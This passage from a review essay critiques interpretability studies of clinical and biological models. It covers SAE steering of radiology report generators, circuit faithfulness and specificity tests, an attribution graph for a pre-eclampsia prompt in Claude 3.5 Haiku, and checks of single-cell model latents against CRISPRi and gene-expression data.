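Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, chose latents by their effects instead of their names. At each of four layers, they removed about 500 candidate latents one at a time while a model wrote 100 reports, and counted how many errors of each type appeared or disappeared. They then set the harmful latents to zero and doubled the helpful ones. To avoid adding the SAE's reconstruction errors to the model, they applied only the difference the edit made:

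new activation = old activation + α × (decoded edited latents − decoded original latents)

This improved a standard score called GREEN for all three models they tested. For RadVLM, the score rose from 27.7% to 28.8% on 3,314 X-rays, but the total number of significant errors rose too:

| Error | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Missed findings | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 |
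| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| All significant errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The score can rise even when total errors rise, because it equals correct findings divided by correct findings plus errors. For example, a report with three correct findings, four missed ones and three false ones scores 3/10 = 0.30. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, errors rise from seven to eight, but the score rises to 4/12 = 0.33. Steering made RadVLM report more findings, which helps some patients and sends others for tests they don't need. On a second collection of X-rays, total errors did fall, because missed findings fell by 850 and false ones rose by 223.

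The screening may also have assigned some of the selected latents the wrong role. At one layer, removing any of 494 of the 500 candidates increased false findings, and it would be surprising if nearly every latent independently prevented them. All 500 comparisons used the same 100 unedited reports, so if those reports happened to contain few false findings, almost any disturbance would look harmful. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared several versions of their method, but none used randomly chosen latents, which would show how much of the effect would come from any disturbance.

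### A latent can predict a property without controlling it

Antibody models are well suited to testing whether a latent that correlates with a property also controls it, because software can identify the gene behind each generated antibody. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied p-IgGen, a small model that generates antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. They looked for latents that predict whether a sequence uses IGHJ4, a common gene segment that codes for the end of the antibody's heavy chain.

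The best latent from a TopK SAE predicted IGHJ4 with an F1 of 0.75, but raising any of the top three latents didn't reliably increase the share of generated antibodies that used the gene. Two of the three were active on amino acids that all human IGHJ genes encode at the same position, and the third on one that only IGHJ4 encodes. The latents seem to detect the gene's product as it appears, and by then the choice of gene may already be fixed. Similarly, a latent for the word "pneumothorax" might become active only after a report has mentioned one.

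The team then trained Ordered SAEs, which push general properties into the earliest latents. Raising latent 12 steadily increased the share of IGHJ4, and raising latent 49 reduced it. The correlations between steering strength and the gene's share were 0.94 and −0.98. Similar latents steered another gene in two larger or differently built models. The latents that steered well were harder to interpret because they were active throughout the sequence.

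The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ordering, because the TopK SAE for p-IgGen also had four times as many latents and trained on 18 times as many sequences. Haque and colleagues also didn't steer with random directions. Steering more strongly in any direction could gradually favor one gene over the others, so the correlation of 0.94 shows a steady effect but doesn't show that it is specific to the direction they chose.

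The model may still use the TopK latents even though the interventions on them failed. If a concept is split over several latents, raising one may have little effect. Raising them together would test that.

### A random control that may barely touch the model

One of these clinical studies, *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026), did steer random latents. Models of the same kind were trained to outline brain tumors on MRI scans, separately for adults, children and patients in sub-Saharan Africa, and latents were matched across the models' SAEs. Steering latents found only in the adult model strongly changed its accuracy on adults and had less effect on the other groups. Steering random latents or latents shared by all the models had little effect.

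This is better evidence than a result with no control, but the main results don't show whether the control edits were as large as the others. The team often edited a latent by multiplying its activation by a constant. In a sparse code, a randomly chosen latent is usually zero, so multiplying it usually changes nothing. If the control edits were made this way, they would have had little effect because they hardly changed any activations.

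Ahmed and colleagues also used steering to adapt a model trained on adults to children. The model marked too much edema (swelling around the tumor), so they lowered the edema latents. The Dice score for edema, which measures overlap with the correct outline, rose from 39.4% to 74.2%, while the score for dead tissue fell slightly, from 59.6% to 57.5%. Adapting a children's model to adults by raising the edema latents worked less well. Edema improved from 45.2% to 49.3%, but dead tissue fell from 59.5% to 55.0% and actively growing tumor from 78.3% to 73.3%, so the average got worse. Scaling the latents instead of adding a constant gave a small overall improvement.

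None of the six studies of latent edits reports a random direction that was clearly equal in size to the edit under test:

| Study | Edit | Random comparison | Equal in size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Removing or fixing latents | Random encoder | Not stated in the main results |
| Mu and Chen | Suppressing latents, then retraining | None, but an equal number of mortality latents | Only in number |
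| *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* | Adding a latent's direction | None in the main results | Not applicable |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Zeroing and doubling latents | None | Not applicable |
| Haque and colleagues | Adding a latent's direction | None | Not applicable |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Scaling or shifting latents | Random latents | Not stated in the main results |

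### Edits outside the model's normal range

Even with a matched control, an edit can mislead researchers if it puts the model in a state no patient would produce. Suppose a latent for chest drains ranges from 0 to 5 on real X-rays, and a later unit computes ReLU(latent − 20) and adds the result to the pneumothorax score. For every real patient, that unit adds zero. If researchers set the latent to 50, the unit adds 30 to the score, and they conclude that the latent controls the diagnosis. The network does contain this effect, but it never influences a patient's care because no real X-ray pushes the latent above 20.

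Wu and colleagues set a latent to 50 on blank text, which is open to this objection. The MAIRA-2 team tried strengths from 1 to 100 and chose 10 because it produced noticeable changes while keeping the reports normal. The average activation vector in that model had a length of about 22, so the edit was still nearly half as long as the activation if the latent's direction had length 1, as is usual. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that stronger steering fragmented the reports.

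Setting a latent to zero can also give it an abnormal value. For example, a latent that tracks heart size may be active on every X-ray. Replacing its value with its average, or with its value from another patient, keeps it within the normal range. Two other useful controls are starting with very small edits to check that the effect grows smoothly, and reporting the range of values on real patients next to the values used in the experiment.

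Checking the output can also catch an edit that makes the model produce nonsense. Haque and colleagues used a separate protein model to score the plausibility of their steered antibodies, which scored about as well as natural ones. But a generated report can read well even when the activations behind it are far from normal.

### When the rest of the model makes up for the edit

An edit can also have too small an effect. Suppose two latents both detect chest drains and a later layer uses whichever is larger. If both are at 5, removing either one still leaves the later layer with an input of 5, so the score doesn't change. Removing both reduces that input to 0. Researchers who tested one latent at a time would conclude that the model doesn't use drains.

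As a control, researchers can remove latents in groups as well as one at a time. They can also hold later components at their pre-edit values, then release them. If the score falls while the components are held and recovers when they are released, the later layers were compensating for the edit. Researchers can also train a simple classifier on a later layer after the edit. If the classifier can still identify patients with a drain, the edit didn't remove that information, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

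Retraining gives a model more opportunity to compensate for an edit. Mu and Chen subtract what the SAE attributes to the artifact latents and deliberately keep the rest, including the SAE's reconstruction error. Traces of the formatting could survive in what remains, and later layers could learn to use them during retraining. A classifier trained to detect formatting in the edited activations would show how much is left. The same caution applies to the repair of the chest-drain shortcut.

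### When changing one concept changes others

Spillover has several causes, which call for different responses. The directions for two findings may overlap. If the direction for drains has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction the model uses for pleural effusion, adding 10 units along the first also adds 3 units along the second. The latent's name may also be wrong or too narrow, so that a "drain" latent also represents fluid. Finally, the findings may occur together in patients. When the MAIRA-2 team raised the latent for effusion, one report also gained a possible atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that often accompanies fluid. A radiologist might consider that change reasonable.

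To detect spillover, a study must at least count changes in all other codes or findings, as several of these studies did. The fairest way to compare edits is to adjust each one until they all have the same effect on the target, then compare their side effects. The study of six ECG models did this for latents and raw units, and researchers could do the same for random directions.

Researchers can compare the edited reports with real patients to separate real medical associations from errors. Suppose 30% of patients with an effusion also have atelectasis, compared with 10% of those without. If raising the effusion latent in reports without an effusion increases mentions of atelectasis from 10% to 30%, the model may have learned the association from its training data. An increase to 80% would need another explanation. Even the smaller increase would be a problem for a hospital that wanted to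 change only one finding in a report.

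## Can a circuit in a clinical model be shown to be the right one?

Changing a latent can show that a model uses a concept. Researchers who propose a circuit make a larger claim, that a particular set of parts and connections produces the answer and the rest of the network hardly matters. The true circuit is known for some test networks but not for clinical models, so researchers judge a clinical circuit by what happens when they run it alone, remove it, or try it on other inputs.

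### How researchers score a circuit

| Property | Test | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Run the circuit with everything outside it replaced | It behaves like the full model |
| Completeness | Remove the circuit and run the rest | The rest can't do the task |
| Minimality | Count the circuit's connections as a share of the model's | The share is small |
| Specificity | Compare the damage from removing this circuit with the damage from removing circuits for other tasks | This circuit's removal harms its own task far more |

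The names vary between papers. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, call the removal test "necessity".

A common faithfulness score, the normalised one from the MIB benchmark, measures how far a circuit raises m, the margin in favour of the right answer. The scale runs from 0%, the value of m with all activity replaced, to 100%, its value in the full model.

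Suppose a pneumothorax classifier scores X-rays of collapsed lungs 4.0 points higher than matching X-rays of healthy ones. This difference, m, falls to 0 when researchers replace all the model's activity with its activity on the healthy X-rays. Circuits A and B each have 100 connections, but A runs through features for the lung border and B through features for the chest drain. Each gives an m of 3.4 when run alone, so each has a faithfulness of 3.4/4.0 = 85%. Yet they share only 10 of their 190 distinct connections, or about 5%.

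This can happen if every X-ray of a collapsed lung in the test shows both a drain and a visible lung border, and a later layer responds strongly to either. A completeness test would expose the problem. Removing only circuit A leaves a score of 3.4 because circuit B takes over, but removing both leaves 0. The two circuits together are the better explanation, but a search for the smallest circuit with at least 80% faithfulness would stop at one of them. If it stopped at circuit B, the hospital would wrongly conclude that the classifier can't detect a collapsed lung without a drain.

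### Two circuits that both pass

Something similar happens in a real network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if the sentence mentions Mary and John and then says John gave something away, the model should name Mary as the recipient. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

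| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's connections | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy when run alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so both circuits pass the completeness test as well as the faithfulness test.

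The last row is puzzling because the model fails when the first circuit is removed, even though more than 90% of the second remains. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are vital to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so 96 is about twice the number expected by chance, despite the penalty for overlap. However, Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with three connections, and after removing any one of them, they could still find other good circuits.

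The search sets everything outside the circuit to zero and then adjusts which of some 32,500 connections stay on, so it might assemble a route that can do the task but that the intact model doesn't use. Geng and colleagues found that replacement with zeros often favours the worse circuit, which makes this a serious worry.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a case of pre-eclampsia

The best-known circuit from a medical example comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small general-purpose model released in October 2024. In their prompt, the researchers described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They then asked the model which one other symptom to ask about.

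The model answered "visual disturbances", and its next most likely answer was proteinuria, or protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, though the prompt never named the condition.

To trace the answer, the team used transcoders with 30 million latents and built an attribution graph. They then sorted the important latents into groups by hand:

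1. Latents for the pregnancy, the abdominal pain, the headache, the blood pressure and the liver results were active on the description of the patient.
2. These fed a group of latents for pre-eclampsia. The pregnancy latents contributed most, followed by those for blood pressure.
3. Latents for a competing explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were active at the same time.
4. The pre-eclampsia latents fed latents for further signs of the condition, including visual problems and proteinuria.

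If the graph is right, the answer depends on the pre-eclampsia latents. When the team suppressed them in the original model, the latents for the further signs switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

That is better evidence than a drop in the probability of "visual disturbances" alone. Almost any large disruption to the model could lower that probability, but few would make it produce a sensible question about the competing diagnosis. The experiment supports the claim that the model used these latents, and it gives some support to the role the team assigned them.

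### What the pre-eclampsia graph leaves open

The team suppressed the latents on a single prompt. One success in one attempt would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, even if they had picked the prompt at random. But they didn't pick it at random. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. They also describe this case as a textbook one with a clear diagnosis.

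They give graphs for three more patients, which are less clear. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the model suggested asking about neck stiffness. Latents for bleeding around the brain supported that answer, but latents for meningitis, an unlikely diagnosis, were also active. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Latents for a blocked heart artery contributed to that answer, but the listed symptoms activated them only weakly, and the team couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

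Like other graphs of its kind, this one also describes a replacement model that only approximates the real one. Running the suppression in the original model partly addresses this weakness, but some of the agreement between the results and the graph is automatic. The method holds activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so effects up to that layer must match the graph's direct predictions. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in the final answer.

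The grouping is harder to defend because the "pre-eclampsia" group combined latents that respond to the word itself, latents that respond to discussion of the condition's symptoms, and latents that respond to the condition in general. Suppressing the whole group may therefore have removed some symptom information directly. If so, the experiment can't show that the model went from the symptoms to a diagnosis and only then to a new symptom. It would help to suppress the three kinds separately, and to suppress an equally active group, such as the gallbladder latents, which should leave "visual disturbances" in place. The team did fix its labels and groups before measuring any effects, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

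*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping of neurons. It groups neurons that respond to the same input words and raise or lower the same outputs, then has language models describe each group and score the descriptions. On questions about state capitals, descriptions of what activates a group scored about as well as human ones (0.77 against 0.78), and descriptions of its effects scored better (0.81 against 0.65). But the groups had a silhouette score of only 0.07 to 0.19, where 1 means clearly separate and 0 means that neighbouring groups run into each other, and people still had to choose the number of groups. Automatic grouping is easier to repeat, but the neurons may not fall into clearly separate groups.

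### Would another patient give the same circuit?

A circuit for diagnosing pre-eclampsia should be much the same across patients with the condition, and different from the circuit for diagnosing a broken wrist. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested both in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, logic and school science questions.

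For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that made the cut in at least half of the examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they computed

specificity gap = (fall in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit) − (average fall from removing the other tasks' circuits)

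They did this for whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) and again for individual neurons. The results below are for two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Parts of the circuit | Consistency (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity gap in percentage points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

The component circuits were consistent, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were blocks of neurons that are probably useful for any task. The neuron circuits, by contrast, mattered mainly to their own task, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

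In a preliminary test on Gemma 2, SAE latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. If this carries over to medicine, a latent circuit traced on one patient may be of little use for understanding how the model handles the next.

The choice of method mattered as much as the choice of task. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A comparison of circuits for two diseases would have to use the same method for both, and even then the result might not hold for another method.

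### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when circuits vary. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the variation often means very little. They used a copying task in which a model is given a string of unrelated words, then the start of the string again, and has to supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control. They extracted a circuit three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

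In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so most of the variation came from repeating the extraction. The team then took the connections that every condition shared and added those found for only one band. This raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others, so the "specialised" connections helped the other bands almost as much. Swapping internal activity between bands also worked at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. The team concludes that there was one mechanism, and that repeated extractions represented it with different but interchangeable connections.

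A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a difference. To check this, the team trained small networks to switch between two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules.

They also found that lenient scoring can make a poor circuit look accurate. When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in it, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Readers can therefore learn little from a clinical circuit's faithfulness score unless they know which connections were kept.

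Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give more weight to the differences. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task still worked on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. One Qwen circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 for questions about the first item in a list, but 0.27 for questions about the eighth.

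They also showed that one circuit can combine two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an unrelated task, recalling which object was in which box, and extracted a single circuit from the mixture:

| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both tasks mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looks excellent on both tasks, and nothing in its scores reveals that it contains two different computations.

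The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion task, which is very close to the copying task, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Most of the transfer failures they found came from changes that might require a different computation, such as moving an item within a list, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were.

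Both studies also suggest that overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits share a mechanism. The copying circuits could replace each other with an overlap of 0.37, while Rai and colleagues' seven pairs in which neither circuit could replace the other had a median overlap of 0.45. The networks and methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but low overlap doesn't establish a second mechanism.

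Chen and colleagues interpret their two GPT-2 circuits as separate mechanisms that coexist in the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues would probably call them two samples of one mechanism. Each set of connections is enough for the task, but that can't show which interpretation is right. One would have to compare the circuits' intermediate steps, for instance by swapping activity between the circuits.

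A hospital should test whether a circuit found in one patient group also works on another before concluding that the classifier treats the groups differently. The classifier may treat men and women the same way even if their pneumothorax circuits share few connections, but there is reason to suspect a difference if the men's circuit doesn't work on women.

### Circuit studies of clinical models

Few circuit studies of clinical models seem to exist. Two arXiv searches, which covered clinical language models but not imaging models, found only one, and it locates information inside a model without tracing a full circuit. Muhumuza and Kalenzi's work on attention heads in chest X-ray models comes close to a circuit study. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to general-purpose models that handle images and text, though human experts derive the final circuit.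 Researchers have also traced circuits in models of single cells.

The clinical study, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), examines the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct. When prompted to describe imaginary patients, the model made 98% of those with sarcoidosis female, compared with about 64% in US data. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94% and 76%.

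To find where the model represents gender, they copied activity from the word "Male" in a short sentence into the run that wrote the description, one layer and word at a time. They scored each location by

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p and p* are the probabilities of "Male" before and after patching. If patching raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98 = 0.5. The highest scores came from layer 18, at the last part of the disease's name. Race was more spread out, and patching a run of neighbouring layers together changed it more often than patching a single layer.

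The team then checked the result in several ways:

- **Changing the output.** Patching layer 18 at normal strength didn't change the patients' gender, but at twice the strength or more it made every patient male.
- **Checking the text.** A different language model found the patched descriptions about as predictable as the originals, so the edit hadn't turned them into nonsense.
- **Changing the source.** Activity from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer had the same effect as activity from "Male".
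- **Leaving medicine.** The prostate patch also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 new sentences about people's jobs.
- **Comparing with an edit to the prompt.** On 1,000 hospital summaries, patching made the model predict a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. Stating the patient's gender in the prompt gave 3.6 points.

The last check is especially useful because it doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation of the activations. It was less reassuring for race, where patching produced a gap of 8.3 points between Black and white patients and stating the race produced a gap of 4.3. Ahsan and colleagues note that implicit and explicit bias may differ, but the patch could also have exaggerated the effect because it doubled the activity it copied.

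The depression test also used a different patch. It replaced the model's whole running state at the end of the prompt, whereas the experiments that located gender had replaced the output of one block of neurons at the disease's name. The result shows that gender information can change the prediction, but not that the information normally travels through the location found earlier. The study covers one model and doesn't test whether a circuit is faithful or complete.

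### Why diagnosis is harder than completing a sentence

Standard circuit tasks use minimal pairs, where swapping one name in a sentence changes the right answer and almost nothing else, but a diagnosis rarely depends on one word. Suppose researchers lower the blood pressure in the pre-eclampsia prompt from 162/98 to 118/72. The patient is pregnant in both versions, so the pregnancy latents have nearly the same activity in both runs, and copying that activity from one run to the other has almost no effect. A circuit built from this pair would leave out pregnancy, the strongest influence in Lindsey and colleagues' graph. Removing the pregnancy instead would change too much, including which diseases are possible and how a doctor would read every other finding.

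The circuit also depends on which answer m compares with the chosen one. The sentence task has one right name and one wrong name, but "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" are both good answers to the pre-eclampsia question. Suppose the pre-eclampsia latents add 3 points to each of them and nothing to "decreased appetite". The latents then contribute 3 points if m compares visual disturbances with decreased appetite, but if m compares visual disturbances with proteinuria, they contribute 0 and drop out of the circuit. Neither circuit is wrong, because one explains how the model chooses between visual disturbances and decreased appetite, and the other explains how it chooses between visual disturbances and proteinuria.

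Diagnosis also allows several routes to the same answer. A model could suggest visual disturbances because it has recognised pre-eclampsia, or because headaches and visual symptoms often appear together in text about migraine. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models typically have parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability and can substitute for one another. They conclude that we shouldn't infer from one good answer that a model will be competent at related questions. Finding a circuit that follows a medically sound route therefore doesn't rule out an unsound one beside it. To check, researchers would have to suppress the sound route and see whether the model still gives the same answer.

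Correlated clinical findings make both specificity and faithfulness harder to judge. Pre-eclampsia and long-standing high blood pressure share signs, so their circuits should overlap, and a small specificity gap between them wouldn't be a fault. In Li and Subramani's study, the only neuron circuits that overlapped much were those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

When two features usually occur together, a circuit can also score well on average even though the model uses a different mechanism on some inputs. Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set have a chest drain. A circuit that runs mainly through the drain might have a faithfulness of 1.0 on those X-rays and 0.25 on the rest. If the full model's score is equally strong in both groups, the overall faithfulness is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. Rai and colleagues tried to find such subgroups automatically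 by clustering examples according to which connections mattered. This separated the seven pairs of versions whose circuits failed in both directions, but for the other pairs it wasn't consistently better than splitting the examples at random. A hospital would probably have to suspect the drain already, label the X-rays for it, and score the two groups separately.

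## Can laboratory experiments and patient outcomes check what no annotator knows?

Lindsey and colleagues' pre-eclampsia circuit makes sense to doctors because they already know the signs of pre-eclampsia. If a model has learned something nobody has described about a disease, no doctor can label it, and no experiment inside the model can show that it is true of patients. Researchers can still derive a prediction from a latent or circuit and check it against data that came from neither the model nor the annotators.

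Researchers can test a latent against patient outcomes even if nobody knows what it means. For example, they could record the activation of an unnamed latent in a chest X-ray model for 10,000 patients, then check three years later whether those with high values developed more lung disease. In a laboratory, they can turn down a gene and see whether the latents that supposedly represent its effects change. These tests mainly provide evidence about whether a structure in the model also exists in patients.

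### Comparing image latents with gene activity

One molecular check is to run Xenium on the same tissue that the model analyzed. This laboratory technique records where RNA from hundreds or thousands of genes lies in a slice of tissue. Each type of cell expresses characteristic genes, so these positions show where, for example, the plasma cells are.

Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, used Xenium data to test SAEs trained on eight pathology models and three models for ordinary photographs. They sorted each SAE's latents into 3,000 groups and looked for the group that best followed each of 52 cell types across the tissue. They scored each match by

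Q = ρ − 3U

where ρ is the correlation between the group's activation and the cell type's marker genes, and U is a penalty for also following other cell types. Without the penalty, a single group for immune cells in general could be the best match for several types.

Average correlations were 0.30–0.37 for the pathology models and 0.21–0.23 for the photograph models. The difference was largest for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, where the averages were 0.57 and 0.09. No model had a group that followed mast cells.

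Gene measurements weren't used in training, so a good match is evidence that the activations contain information about the cell type. But the photograph models scored more than half as high as the pathology models, so much of the match doesn't require training on pathology. Vilars and colleagues also didn't change any latents, so the results don't show whether a model uses them.

A supervised probe, which learns to predict the marker genes from the whole embedding, did better than the best groups. Its average correlation was 0.33–0.54, depending on the model, compared with 0.21–0.37 for the groups. The true gap may be larger, because the team tested the probe on tissue sections it hadn't seen, but chose and scored the groups on the same sections. The two methods ranked the 11 models in much the same order.

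### Latents in models of single cells

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on tens of millions of individual cells. Geneformer receives a cell's active genes in rank order, and scGPT receives them with their measured levels. Both learn to predict missing parts of this input, so they must learn which genes tend to be active together. It's less clear whether they learn which genes control which, because two genes can be active together when one controls the other or when a third controls both.

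In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both models, producing about 107,000 latents. For each latent, Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes that activated it most overlapped with a known pathway, process or set of interacting proteins more than expected by chance. Between 29% and 59% of latents passed this test, depending on the model and layer.

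Genes in the same pathway are often active together, so a latent that captured only this co-activity could match a database very well. The study also doesn't report how many latents from a random dictionary or an untrained network would match.

Many latents also passed a test inside the model. Removing each of 50 well-annotated Geneformer latents changed the predictions for its matched genes more than those for other genes, by a median factor of 2.4. Part of this difference is automatic, because removing a latent changes the activations only where it was active, and its annotation came from the genes where it was most active.

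### Turning genes down with CRISPRi

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) directs a protein to a chosen gene, where it blocks the cell from reading the gene. This lowers the gene's activity without cutting the DNA. Kendiukhov used a public collection of leukemia cells, each with one gene turned down in this way, to test what Geneformer's latents represent about transcription factors. These are proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes, called their targets. The test had three steps:

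1. Give Geneformer 20 cells in which CRISPRi has turned down one transcription factor.
2. Find the latents whose activation clearly differs from their activation in untreated cells.
3. Check whether the top genes of those latents include more of the factor's known targets than expected by chance.

Turning down a gene changed at least one latent in 92 of 100 cases. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%, 95% interval about 2–17%) changed latents that matched their targets. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success.

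The leukemia cells might have been too uniform for the SAE to learn about many transcription factors, so Kendiukhov retrained it on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. In the best of four layers, 5 of 48 factors passed (10%, interval 5–22%). None of these five was among the three that passed originally. Random sets of three and five factors from the 48 would have no factor in common 71% of the time, so the results are compatible with chance.

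### Did the model, the SAE or the test fail?

Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, because a more varied SAE made so little difference. Kendiukhov's earlier study of the models' attention patterns, which didn't use SAEs, supports this. It also found that the models reflected which genes are active together but added nothing about which genes control which.

The retraining changed only the SAE's training data, though, and kept the same design, number of latents and limit of 32 active at once. If Geneformer represents a factor's targets weakly, or spreads them over many directions, both SAEs could miss them for the same reason.

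The test may also be too hard. The database of known targets is incomplete, and 20 cells per factor is a small sample. Only two or three latents responded to a typical knockdown, so the targets had to be found among about 50 top genes.

Two further comparisons would help separate the explanations. The first would apply the same test to the measured gene activity in the 20 cells, without any model. The second would train a probe on Geneformer's full activations to predict a factor's targets, then test it on factors left out of training.

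| Measured gene activity | Probe on Geneformer | SAE latents | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reveal the targets | Fails | Fail | The test |
| Reveals the targets | Fails | Fail | The model |
| Reveals the targets | Succeeds | Fail | The SAE |

The first comparison matters most because Geneformer receives the cell after the knockdown has changed it. If the measurements themselves reveal the targets of only four or five factors, we shouldn't expect any set of latents to do much better. Without these comparisons, the result shows only that this SAE didn't reveal control relationships in this test, and the claim about Geneformer itself is plausible but unproven. The author ran the CRISPRi test only on Geneformer, so the result is not evidence about scGPT.

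### Circuits as predictions about genes

A traced circuit makes a more specific prediction than a single latent because it has a direction. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) removed latents one at a time and recorded which latents in later layers changed. Many of the connections looked sensible. For example, one ran from DNA damage to halted cell division, the same order as in real cells.

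To test the connections, Kendiukhov paired the top ten genes of the first latent with the top ten of the second. If removing the first latent lowered the second, reducing the expression of a gene from the first list should reduce the expression of the genes in the second. Across 282,250 pairs with CRISPRi data, the predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time. Predicted and measured effect sizes had a rank correlation of only 0.038. For 36 of 599 genes, the predicted targets included more responsive genes than expected at the 5% level, but about 30 would pass that test by chance.

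Even the 56.4% may be no better than guessing. The chance level is 50% only if rises and falls are equally common in the predictions or in the measurements. Otherwise, unrelated predictions agree with the measurements at a rate of

chance agreement = ds + (1 − d)(1 − s)

where d is the share of predictions that are falls and s is the share of measured changes that are falls. About 80% of Geneformer's connections in these leukemia cells predicted a fall. If the gene pairs had the same share and 61% of the measured changes were falls, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 57%. Shuffling the predictions among the gene pairs would give the correct baseline.

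But the test could reject a circuit that is partly right. Each connection produces 100 gene pairs, and even if one gene in the first list controls one in the second, the other 99 predictions may be wrong. CRISPRi experiments also measure cells after they have had time to adjust, so the measured changes include indirect effects.

The test is also limited because Kendiukhov traced only the latents with the richest annotations. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) instead traced all 4,065 active latents in one Geneformer layer. Eight of the 20 most connected latents (40%) had no annotation, close to the 46% without one in the whole layer, so being well annotated is no sign that a latent matters to the model. Selecting latents by annotation also excludes those that might reveal unknown biology.

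### Predicting disease years after a CT scan

Clinical researchers can test a latent by seeing which patients later become ill, although they can't turn down a gene in those patients. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, studied 14,652 Stanford patients who had abdominal CT scans. They trained separate SAEs on embeddings of the scans, the radiologists' reports and the patients' laboratory results, which gave 4,285 latents. They then tested each latent against 141 diseases first diagnosed one to four years after the scan.

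For each pair, they fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βc

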